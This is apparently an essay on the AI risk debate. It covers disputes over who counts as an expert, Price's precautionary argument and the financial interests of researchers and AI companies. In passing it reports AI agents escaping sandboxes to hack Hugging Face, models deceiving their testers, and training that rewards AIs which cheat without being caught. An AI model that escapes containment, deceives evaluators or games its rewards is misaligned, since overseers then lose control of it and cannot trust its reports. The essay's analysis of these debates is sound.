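Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what ethics and safety researchers write about rather than who they write with. Their sample of 3,550 papers has 1,770 on ethics, which are the proceedings of the field's two main conferences, and 1,780 on safety. Of the safety papers, 383 came from an earlier review and the other 1,397 from the researchers' list of organisations and individual authors. They compared the words in titles and abstracts and used a language model to measure how similar the texts were. One of them also sorted every paper by hand into categories of risk and remedy.

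Words such as "injustice" and "disparity" were typical of the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" of the safety papers. Ethics researchers often involved the people affected by a system in its design, a method almost absent from the safety papers. Safety researchers checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, which ethics researchers did not do. But both groups studied how to explain what models do, how AI tests can mislead, and how weak AI governance is. The two sets of papers also became more similar over time, mainly because the safety papers became more like the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have contributed by making all scientific prose sound alike.

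They chose the ethics papers by conference and the safety papers mainly by laboratory, which could by itself create differences between the groups. The ethics papers come from a conference on fairness and accountability, so a technical paper on bias that appeared at NeurIPS would be missing, although its author might be a leading figure in AI ethics. The ethics papers will therefore look less technical than the work of ethics researchers as a whole. Laboratories have no such theme, but many on the list are companies or non-profits that employ mostly engineers, so the safety papers will look more technical than papers from a conference on the social side of safety would.

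Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used different exclusion rules for the two fields. They excluded safety papers about a particular application, such as safe AI for electricity grids, but kept ethics papers about applications, including mental health tools and facial recognition. They then found that ethics researchers focus more on the effects of AI systems in use. That is probably true, but their rules would have produced some of the difference even if the two fields had been identical.

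They acknowledge that their approach, which they chose because AI safety had no conference of its own to sample, may suffer from selection bias. A fairer comparison would apply one rule to both groups. For example, it could take every paper from the same universities and companies and have readers who cannot see the authors' names sort them by subject. Roytburg and Miller did use one rule for both groups, but their study has the problem with labels. Since the two studies have different faults and both find a divide, there probably is one, but neither reliably measures its size.

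Neither study recorded what the authors it covered think about AI risk. A researcher who writes about backdoors may put P(doom) at zero, and Kasirzadeh, who writes about injustice, signed the extinction statement. Matching co-authorship records to survey answers would show whether researchers' estimates are closer to those of their co-authors than to those of other researchers who work on the same subject for the same kind of employer.

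## How people in the debate argue over who counts as an expert

Co-authorship records show who works with whom, but people argue openly about AI risk mostly outside conference papers, in interviews, editorials, essays, social media posts and even, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes, public wagers. Much of this argument is about who has a right to an opinion. Five claims about this come up repeatedly. All are boundary work in Gieryn's sense, since each counts some people as experts and excludes others.

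A claim about who counts as an expert can benefit the person making it and still be correct. One way to test the claim is to ask whether that person would accept the same rule if it favoured an opponent.

### Only people who build AI can judge it

Eric Schmidt, a computer scientist who used to run Google, once advised the public to ignore Elon Musk's fears about AI because Musk was, in the words of a ZDNet headline, "no computer scientist". Musk's qualifications had not improved by May 2023, when Schmidt came to a similar conclusion and warned that AI posed an existential risk and could kill or harm many people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites reports of both statements.

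Sceptics still use boundary work to exclude rivals as amateurs. In 2026, for example, Michael I. Jordan complained about young company staff who have never built a product. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists a common objection to AI safety research, that the researchers do not write code. He replies that nobody needs to work in a laboratory to understand the danger of biological weapons.

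People who are worried about AI also appeal to the authority of those who build it. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Bengio said that scientists at the leading companies have a unique insight into the most advanced models. He said they often notice risks months before the public can use a model, so society should take their views very seriously. These remarks come from an AI-written news summary, 金融界's *本吉奥、辛顿分别就AI生存性风险发声，认为约束不足时AI能力持续提升或致严重后果* (2026). Bengio's position is milder than Schmidt's because he gives insiders' views extra weight without telling anyone else to be quiet.

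The milder version is sound for questions about what current models do, but much weaker for extinction, which also depends on later models, computer security and how governments react. Yampolskiy's comparison with biological weapons is also flawed, because outsiders know from past pandemics that pandemics are dangerous, but there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. An outsider must therefore rely either on abstract argument or on the people who have seen the systems. The rule cannot settle the dispute anyway, because people who have built AI hold every position in it.

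### Building AI is not expertise in its safety

Yampolskiy reverses the first claim. He points out that most AI researchers specialise in areas such as computer vision or knowledge representation, which does not make them experts on safety, just as someone who knows everything about cement may know nothing about where to put the emergency exits. He calls such people "wrong experts". Field quoted this argument in 2025. Researchers in a new specialism are claiming authority over a subject that those in an older and more prestigious one regard as their own.

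The argument is right as far as it goes, and Collins and Evans would agree with it, but it doesn't settle who the right experts are. Fire engineers can study buildings that burned down, and security specialists can show that they can break into a system. An AI safety researcher can show that a particular model deceives its testers, which demonstrates real expertise about that model, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting AI takeovers.

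Yampolskiy also applies his rule unevenly. He thinks a lack of formal training should greatly reduce the weight of a public intellectual's opinion, and his examples are atheist writers, web developers and psychologists. The same rule would count against Yudkowsky, who did not go to university, and the philosopher Bostrom, whose work Yampolskiy cites as refuting one of the objections.

He is inconsistent about consensus too. When sceptics say that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that reality is not decided by vote. Yet he defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. His evidence for this consensus includes open letters, one of them about autonomous weapons, which someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still sign. He also locates the consensus mainly in the AI safety community. If people join that community largely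 because they are worried about AI, experts drawn from it will agree that there is a risk whether or not there is one.

Yampolskiy's remedy for scepticism about AI risk is education. He thinks it is hard for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature and stay unconvinced, but many of the researchers Gates interviewed heard the main arguments and rejected them. Yampolskiy notes that sceptics also want to educate people. In 2009 an AAAI panel of AI researchers doubted the "radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" and proposed telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

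In 2026 LeCun, the best-known sceptic, used Yampolskiy's argument himself. When Forlini asked him about OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, he answered that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The agents were supposed to stay inside sandboxes (sealed test environments), but he called these "leaky and horribly designed". On his account, the people who built the agents were not experts in containing them. He concluded that competent engineers could have prevented the incident. A worried reader could accept everything he said about the companies and conclude that they will fail again with a more dangerous system.

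### Eminence in another science or in business earns a hearing

In the mid-2010s, most of the famous people who warned about AI did not work on it. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, followed these warnings through the press from 2014 to 2018 and into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos, a sociologist of technology, calls the people who gave them "expanding experts" because they extended the authority of their undoubted expertise in one subject to another, where their knowledge was questionable. AI specialists were mostly absent from the debate. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos describes the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk as having "little to no AI programming knowledge".

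Here Galanos judges who counts as an expert as well as describing how others do so. The test, programming knowledge, is the sceptics' own, and it is not obviously the right one for a question about humanity's future. Galanos (2019), in *AI hype and experts*, similarly criticised Bostrom's book for relying on data that were suspicious "in terms of expertise". Collins and Evans argued that sociologists may reasonably say who is an expert, but a sociologist who does so has to defend the test like anyone else.

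Other work by the same sociologist complicates the idea that celebrities had pushed specialists aside. For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They admitted that specialists had little part in making policy about their own work, but showed little desire to change this. Many said that they had to exaggerate a bit to win funding. They also acknowledged that they disagreed about what AI is. This suggests that a minister who wanted to consult specialists would have had trouble finding willing ones and getting a single answer from them.

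Eminent outsiders still get a hearing. In 2026 the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Jacob Tsimerman, both winners of the Fields Medal, spoke about extinction, although Gowers said he was not an expert. Outsiders who offer reassurance get a hearing too. Forlini cites LeCun's opinion that the rogue AI incidents were preventable, then adds that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, agrees. Bessent made his career in finance, so his opinion adds almost nothing to LeCun's on a question about sandboxes.

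Being eminent in another field shows that someone can follow a difficult argument, so it is fair to listen to them once, but it is a poor reason to adopt their estimate of AI risk.

### Three winners of one prize

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, so no one can dismiss them as people who have never built anything. Their disagreement about AI risk is a convenient test of whether scientific standing determines a person's position.

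In September 2026 an interviewer asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%. He said that 10% was not unreasonable, but that nobody really knows how to make such an estimate, because nothing like it has happened before. According to 金融界's summary, Bengio worries that companies may be hiding the problem of AI with the wrong goals instead of solving it, because their methods in effect reward AIs that cheat without getting caught. He also points out that AI can now plan over days or weeks, and thinks the danger will be much worse if it learns to plan strategically over longer periods.

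*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that AI taking over the world was science fiction. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces what people already know. He expects AI to progress gradually in many areas, so that no superhuman AI will appear suddenly. He thinks developing AI with proper standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

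These are disagreements about how AI works and how it will develop, and all three men can claim to know the subject. If scientific capital determined opinions, three people who won the same prize for the same line of work should agree. Two of them also hold the opposite opinion to what Bourdieu's theory, in its simplest form, predicts for the most honoured members of a field. Three cases cannot show that standing has no influence on anyone. Hinton's history is better evidence about the influence of standing than the comparison with LeCun. He began his public warnings in 2023, about four years after winning the Turing Award. His standing had not fallen, so something else must explain the change, such as the AI systems that appeared in those years. LeCun has been more consistent. Yampolskiy's 2021 paper quotes him arguing that evolution gave people the desire to control resources, and that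 engineers have no reason to build it into AI.

Scientific capital has a more visible effect on who gets attention, and the Turing Award gets its winners into the news whichever opinion they hold. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) introduces Bengio as one of the "godfathers" of AI. A Fortune headline about LeCun's lack of concern gives him the same title. 박's report also mentions the Turing Award after LeCun's name.

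Galanos's finding that AI specialists are absent from the debate is therefore out of date. In the later talk, Galanos does discuss Hinton. For years, specialists in neural networks avoided the label "AI", while their rivals, who programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules, dismissed neural networks as advanced statistics and often criticised talk of existential risk. On Galanos's account, Hinton's return to the label and his role as a commentator on the danger helped make "AI" mean neural networks. This may be right about how the word's meaning changed, but it does not explain why Hinton warns of danger. He could have returned to the label and promised cures for diseases instead. LeCun also comes from neural network research and uses the label, but he gives no such warning.

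Part of the account still holds if the laureates are expanding experts too. Hinton's work on neural networks is a good basis for judging how AI systems learn, but a much poorer one for judging whether rival governments would agree to slow down. LeCun is in the same position when he predicts that companies will adopt proper standards. But this criticism is much weaker than the one Galanos made of Hawking and Musk, because at least half of the question is within the laureates' subject.

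### People who study or suffer present harms are the relevant experts

At a summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023, the American vice-president Kamala Harris spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads this as a challenge to the summit's emphasis on existential risk. The linguist Emily Bender made the point more sharply when she suggested that elites worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first" (quoted in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, 2023).

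This claim counts people without formal qualifications as experts, as Wynne's defenders did with the Cumbrian sheep farmers. It also combines having a stake with having expertise. The woman in Harris's example has an obvious right to a say in AI policy. She also knows things about the harm that a computer scientist does not, such as how the company responded when she complained. None of this helps her estimate the chance of an AI takeover, but Harris was asking about priorities and did not say that it did.

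Knowledge of present harms is relevant to the risk of extinction, though neither side makes much of the connection. Whether companies can keep control of powerful AI depends partly on whether they fix the faults people report to them. AI ethics researchers have spent years reporting faults, and some lost their jobs for it, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*. If they have found that companies ignore such reports until the reports embarrass them, their experience supports the pessimists in AI safety.

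Many AI ethicists say that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from real victims. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, and pair it with an objection from the safety side, that the recommendations of AI ethics are hard to put into practice. The little evidence there is suggests that the distraction is not real. Häggström describes an analysis which found that, by several measures, attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially over the rest of 2023 after two open letters drew attention to extinction. In an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of work on AI ethics. Both results are preliminary, and the first may only reflect growing interest in AI generally after ChatGPT.

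Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) use a different boundary to favour the study of present harms. They reviewed the assumptions behind academic papers on existential risk from AI, and accepted only papers in two databases of peer-reviewed work, on the grounds that these databases have strict standards. Their search in September 2024 found 233 items, and 81 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit. They found bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society.

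The review by Bareis and colleagues covers only peer-reviewed papers, a sensible filter in most subjects but one that here excludes the forum posts and preprints that AI safety relies on. The remaining papers are an odd sample. Bareis and colleagues criticise several of them for tying the danger to machines becoming conscious, an idea Yampolskiy rejects because an AI could be dangerous without any inner experience. The review shows that some of the journal literature is weak, but not that the arguments which persuaded Hinton or Bengio are. Bareis and colleagues also blame "controversial academics like Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord" for spreading alarm, although Bostrom is often controversial for opinions that have no bearing on whether his arguments about AI are sound.

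### My opponents are a cult, or in denial, or do not understand

LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a movement he considers "super toxic". He said that its followers inside AI companies are paranoid and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "deluded". Amodei denies belonging to the movement. LeCun's remarks are a clear example of boundary work because they dismiss people from the discussion without addressing their arguments.

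Others had used the same approach for years. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* collected accusations from both sides. AI ethicists had called the concerns of AI safety a fetish, a pseudo-religion and fearmongering. Some traced those concerns to racism or eugenics by way of "TESCREAL", an acronym that groups effective altruism with six other movements. People in AI safety had called the concerns of AI ethicists dumb, or mere arguments about status, and had gloated over their own press coverage. Readers cannot check every example, because the article withholds some of its sources to protect individuals. Yampolskiy lists dozens of insults that sceptics have directed at AI safety, including "luddite", "alchemists" and "mental masturbation". In the same paper he compares the sceptics to people who deny climate change and recommends calling them out, though he also describes them as very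 smart and otherwise wonderful people.

Häggström expected the AI ethics and AI safety communities to tell each other to be quiet about equally often, but he found that these demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, such as Meredith Whittaker, who called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström is on the safety side, so he may notice these remarks more readily, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found something similar in research papers. They used a language model to look for "radical confrontation", in which a paper discusses the other field mainly to reject it. They found it in 1.5% of the ethics papers and 0.3% of the safety papers, or about 26 and 6 papers. More than 95% of all the papers did not seriously engage with the other field.

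The difference is too large to be chance, although the classification was difficult. The researchers' scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, which is less convincing than independent agreement. Criticising other people's assumptions is also normal in a paper on the ethics of technology but would be strange in one on making neural networks robust. A safety researcher who despises AI ethics would probably say so on a forum rather than in a paper.

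Very few of these accusations help anyone decide who is right. Members of a close group such as effective altruism do not form their opinions independently, but that does not show that their opinions are wrong. LeCun also mentions "mental issues", and Forlini notes that some staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Such distress might distort someone's judgement, but one would also expect it from a sane person with good evidence of danger.

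Saying that an opponent misunderstands the technology can be a good argument if the speaker identifies the mistake. LeCun did so when he said that OpenAI's agents were doing exactly what their operators had asked them to do. Investigators could show that claim to be wrong, because it is about particular events. In a public debate with Bengio in 2023, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell used the phrase "just science fiction", which doesn't identify a mistake. Häggström points out that somebody in 1920 would have thought the same of a moon landing.

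Häggström also offers a psychological explanation for his opponents' views. He suggests that AI ethicists who begin every talk with a joke about the Terminator films may eventually come to believe that the danger is silly. An ethicist could equally suggest that people who begin every talk with extinction come to believe in it. Neither explanation is useful without evidence that the repetition came before the belief.

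The charge that warnings serve the technology industry is the most common of all, and it depends on facts about money and careers.

### Whose work counts as AI safety

People also argue over who counts as an expert by disputing what terms like "AI safety" mean. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that the boundaries of a discipline determine whom the public treats as an expert in it and whom governments invite to discuss it. If AI safety means preventing catastrophe, the organizers of a summit on AI safety can leave out specialists in bias without arguing that bias is unimportant.

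Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition of AI safety that covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy or misinformation, which safety researchers often treat as marginal. They want political discussions of AI safety to include people who study social harms as well as people who study catastrophes. They also want funders and governments to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. A narrow definition excludes some kinds of harm before anyone has compared them with the others.

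Wang shows how the choice of a definition of safety can affect law. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety issue and relied on independent audits. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. The governor vetoed the bill, which Bareis and colleagues say the Center for AI Safety helped draft. An AI model could meet either standard and fail the other. The first definition creates work for auditors who understand discrimination, and the second for people who can test whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

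Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea vague enough that different communities can cooperate on it without agreeing what it means. The Biden administration used the word in an executive order for issues ranging from civil rights to biological security. This vagueness helps when people need to sign the same document but causes problems when someone has to decide which of them to consult first.

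The broad definition seems better for deciding what a government should care about, but it doesn't make everyone in the broader field an expert on all of it. Medicine includes both dermatology and heart surgery, but dermatologists aren't qualified to operate on hearts. Similarly, specialists in biased hiring software don't learn about deceptive AI when the definition of AI safety expands to include their work, nor do specialists in deceptive AI learn employment law.

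Broad definitions can also help people who are alarmed about AI. Yampolskiy counts both discrimination by current systems and the possible extinction of humanity as "AI risk". He can then easily call it unscientific to deny AI risk, since hardly anyone denies that current systems sometimes discriminate. But most of the people he wants to persuade doubt only that AI might cause extinction.

Even the ordinary names for the two groups are claims about what separates them. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* points out that "long term" makes one group sound far-sighted and "near term" makes the other sound short-sighted. "Ethics" is also misleading, because some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are in the group called "safety".

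### What an outsider can infer

A layperson who cannot judge the arguments will get little help from counting prizes, since the prizewinners disagree. It is more useful to split the question into narrower claims and look for ones that both sides accept. LeCun and a safety researcher at OpenAI, who want people to draw opposite conclusions, both say that AI companies are bad at cybersecurity. When people with opposing views agree on a point, it matters much less which of them is the real expert. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that the companies' security is poor, while remaining unsure how dangerous the next systems will be.

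The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that being unsure is enough to justify action. The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers who had designed the booster rockets warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

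For AI, Price proposes a far stricter standard, taken from commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight, which he treats as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the whole species. Anyone who says the danger is too small to bother with must therefore be extraordinarily sure. Price thinks the burden of proof lies with those who dismiss the risk, even if they are experts. He criticises a 2023 editorial in Nature for telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", because in his view the journal's editors could not have known enough to be so certain.

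A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 90% chance that LeCun is right that the risk is zero, and a 10% chance that Hinton is right that it is 10%. The outsider's estimate should then be 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%, which is 100,000 times Price's limit. To get below the limit, the outsider would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that Hinton is wrong. Nobody can justify that much confidence in one Turing Award winner over another. Even the 2022 superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% was far above the limit. The exact ratio means little, since Price's limit applies to a single flight and the estimates apply to years or decades of AI development, but no plausible adjustment for this would eliminate such a large difference.

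One objection is that the calculation treats Hinton's 10% as knowledge, although Hinton says that nobody knows how to produce such a figure. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that counting experts is a poor substitute for evidence and that people should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. The first point is sound, but a government that dismisses Hinton's forecast is relying on an equally uncertain forecast that nothing will go wrong.

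A more serious problem is that such a low threshold admits too many warnings. People can imagine many ways for the world to end, and no one could show that each has a probability below one in ten million. Bareis and colleagues similarly object that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved. Price therefore needs a way to choose which warnings deserve attention, and he proposes listening to experts, "insofar as you can tell who they are". This brings back the dispute over who counts as an expert, which his principle seemed to avoid. Price does some boundary work himself when he places Stuart Russell "a long way from the fringes" because Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures. Price also used to direct research at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so he is not a neutral party.

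But his argument requires much less of the experts than either side usually does. Hinton and Bengio need only know enough about AI for their warning to be better founded than an arbitrary fantasy, and hardly any serious critic denies that they do. They don't have to be right, outnumber the sceptics, or know more than LeCun.

How much harm a mistake would cause affects what people should do, but not what is true. Buying travel insurance gives a passenger no reason to think the plane will crash. Someone who accepts Price's argument should want governments to fund AI testing and research into the danger, and can still agree with LeCun that the danger will probably turn out to be nothing. The argument does not show which precautions are worth taking. A long halt to AI development might delay important medicines or leave the technology to whoever ignored the halt, and harms on that scale would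 also meet a low standard for concern.

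## Employers, money and careers

People on every side of the AI debate accuse their opponents of holding views because they profit from them. The accusation is easy to make because nearly everyone involved would gain if one view or another prevailed, and the sums are now very large.

### What people stand to gain

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its 5,300 employees then held an estimated $232 billion in shares, or roughly $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). That average is misleading, because each of the seven founders holds about $19.9 billion. If the total includes the founders' shares, the other employees have about $17.5 million each. Wages alone cost the company over $100,000 a month per employee (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant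 over $100,000*). OpenAI's roughly 4,000 workers receive an average of $1.5 million in stock-based pay (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*), although its chief executive, Sam Altman, holds no shares and has a salary of $76,000.

Some of this money will go to charity. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme for donating shares, and the founders have pledged 80% of theirs. But Anthropic tells investors that the founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

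Money for AI safety has grown quickly too. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and recruitment in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of this programme expects the 2026 figure to exceed $1 billion. The grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries. A researcher at such an organisation could lose a good job if people stopped believing that AI was dangerous.

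But safety researchers also depend on AI companies doing well. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic. The couple moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic's employees are likely to become another big source of donations. Stan argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that independent scrutiny of the leading companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Stan's example is Redwood Research, a non-profit funded by Coefficient Giving that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Chen, a safety grantmaker, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how much safety funding would survive if the leading companies lost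 80% of their value.

Academics have less money at stake, but they can lose standing. A professor who has spent thirty years on a rival to neural networks would like today's systems to reach their limits soon. Gary Marcus rejected Jacob Coxon's forecast that AI might soon kill everyone. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, so his reputation depends partly on the failures of neural networks. Critics of the industry can also build careers on books, lectures and research centres, with an audience that expects them to keep criticising it.

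| Who | What is at stake | The opinion that would pay best |
|---|---|---|
| Company engineer with shares | The share price | AI is very capable, and safe enough to sell |
| Safety researcher on a grant | The next grant | AI is dangerous, but research can help |
| Professor working on a rival method | Reputation, students and funds | Current methods will soon reach their limits |
| Critic of the industry | Readers, invitations and posts | AI does serious harm now, and companies exaggerate its powers |

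None of these interests simply favours the highest or lowest P(doom). A safety researcher certain of catastrophe would find it as hard to justify a grant as one who saw no danger. The engineer and the safety researcher both gain if people believe AI will soon be extremely powerful, which is the claim the other two would most like to refute.

### Do company leaders play down the danger or advertise it?

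Some critics say the heads of AI companies play down the danger because alarm leads to regulation, lawsuits and nervous customers, while others say they exaggerate it. Even sceptics such as LeCun and Michael I. Jordan disagree about whether warnings help or hurt a company.

The second accusation comes in several versions. In one, company leaders call a product dangerous to convince investors that it is powerful. In another, they do so to bring about regulation that hurts competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Some AI ethicists suspect that companies talk about extinction to divert attention from the harm they already do.

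These versions imply different behavior. If warnings are meant to attract investors, they should be strongest in documents written for investors. A leader who wants to hurt competitors should support rules that small firms would struggle to meet and oppose those that fall mainly on large ones. A leader whose warnings are meant as a distraction should say little about unemployment, fraud or surveillance. A leader who plays down danger should become more reassuring as the company has more to lose, and less favorable to regulation as it gets closer to becoming law.

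Anthropic's prospectus is a good place to test the first version, that warnings of doom help sell shares. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". After a close reading, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is very worried about AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If such warnings attracted investors, one would expect the prospectus to contain many more of them. But lawyers write prospectuses cautiously, and the risk of extinction doesn't help an investor choose between Anthropic and another company.

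Some leaders of AI companies wrote about the risks of AI before their present companies existed. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, when he worked at Google and Anthropic had not been founded. Neither man can have invented the worry to promote his present company's products, though both may have found it useful later.

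Altman's position on regulation has shifted as the first accusation would lead us to expect. In May 2023 he proposed to the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI said it opposed the California bill because such rules should be federal, which is consistent with Altman's 2023 proposal but does not explain his 2025 remark. His lack of shares does not rule out self-interest, since running one of the world's most valuable companies brings power and fame.

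Anthropic judged that the benefits of SB 1047, after amendments, probably outweighed its drawbacks. Since the bill would have applied to Anthropic and spared small firms, this counts against Sacks's accusation, at least in its simplest form. Amodei also warns about harms other than extinction. In a January 2026 essay he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", as Fore reports in the article on Anthropic's share sale. It is therefore hard to explain his warnings about extinction as an attempt to distract from other harms.

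Political donations from AI companies and their executives show that people with similar financial interests can want opposite policies. Leading the Future, a group formed to discourage AI regulation, began with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Financial interest could explain both donations, but the explanation would have to be different for each.

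Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists could check whether its leaders' warnings are profitable by comparing how the share price moves on days when they issue one with how it moves on other days. The effect would be hard to detect because the price also moves for other reasons. It fell 8.5% on its second day of trading for reasons unconnected with any warning. If the price typically moves 4% in a day and a warning moves it 1%, economists would need about 125 warnings to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Even then, the result would not show whether leaders issue warnings because they are profitable.

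### Leaving in order to speak

Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google in a *New York Times* interview published on 1 May 2023. He was 75 and had worked there for ten years. That day, he wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. He had previously thought that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

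Hinton came to believe that his life's work was dangerous while Google was still paying him, so his job did not prevent him from changing his mind. By his own account, though, it did affect what he felt able to say. Financial interest can affect what people believe or what they say, and people in the debate rarely separate the two. An anonymous survey may reveal worries that employees would not voice at a conference, but employees who have persuaded themselves that there is no danger will say so in the survey too. Hinton also had little to lose by 2023, whereas a 28-year-old with the same opinion and a mortgage might have kept quiet. Google had bought his company for $44 million a decade earlier, and few people would have expected him to stay much longer at his age.

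OpenAI's treatment of its former staff is the best-documented case of money affecting speech. On 17 May 2024 *Vox* reported that employees who left had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. *Vox* then published company documents he had signed, which gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. OpenAI released former staff from the agreements within days, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

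On 4 June 2024, 13 people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and six of the 13 signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism over risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with outsiders.

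The silence of OpenAI's former employees before May 2024 is not evidence that they were satisfied, because the company's non-disparagement agreements, which became public that month, discouraged criticism. The agreements also bias public testimony as a whole, since former employees could speak freely if they had something reassuring to say but not if they had a complaint.

Kokotajlo's willingness to risk his shares is strong evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is. He had worked for AI Impacts and another organisation concerned with AI risk before he joined OpenAI, so he was already worried when he arrived. His resignation shows that money did not change his mind and that he had lost confidence in the company.

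The financial significance of a resignation depends on what the person gives up. Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before the share sale. Employees usually keep the shares they have already earned and lose the rest, so a person who resigns after three years may give up a large sum and still be rich. Jordan's remark that young people who resign in protest already have their stock options is fair but incomplete. Someone who keeps shares in a company and then tells the public that its product may kill everyone is unlikely to be trying to raise the share price, unless Jordan is right that warnings are good advertising.

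### One change without the other

If jobs determined opinions, people would seldom change one without changing the other. Several well-known people have done so.

Career interest does not explain very well why Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter changed their minds about AI risk, though both received a great deal of attention for it. Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal both when he thought extinction was too distant to worry about and when he began to warn about it in 2023. He did not found LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, until 2025. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had argued for decades that computers were nowhere near human thought. In 2023 he said that the new systems had overturned his beliefs and terrified him. He had no grant, shares or new post to gain, and he had to admit that he had been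 wrong about the subject that made him famous.

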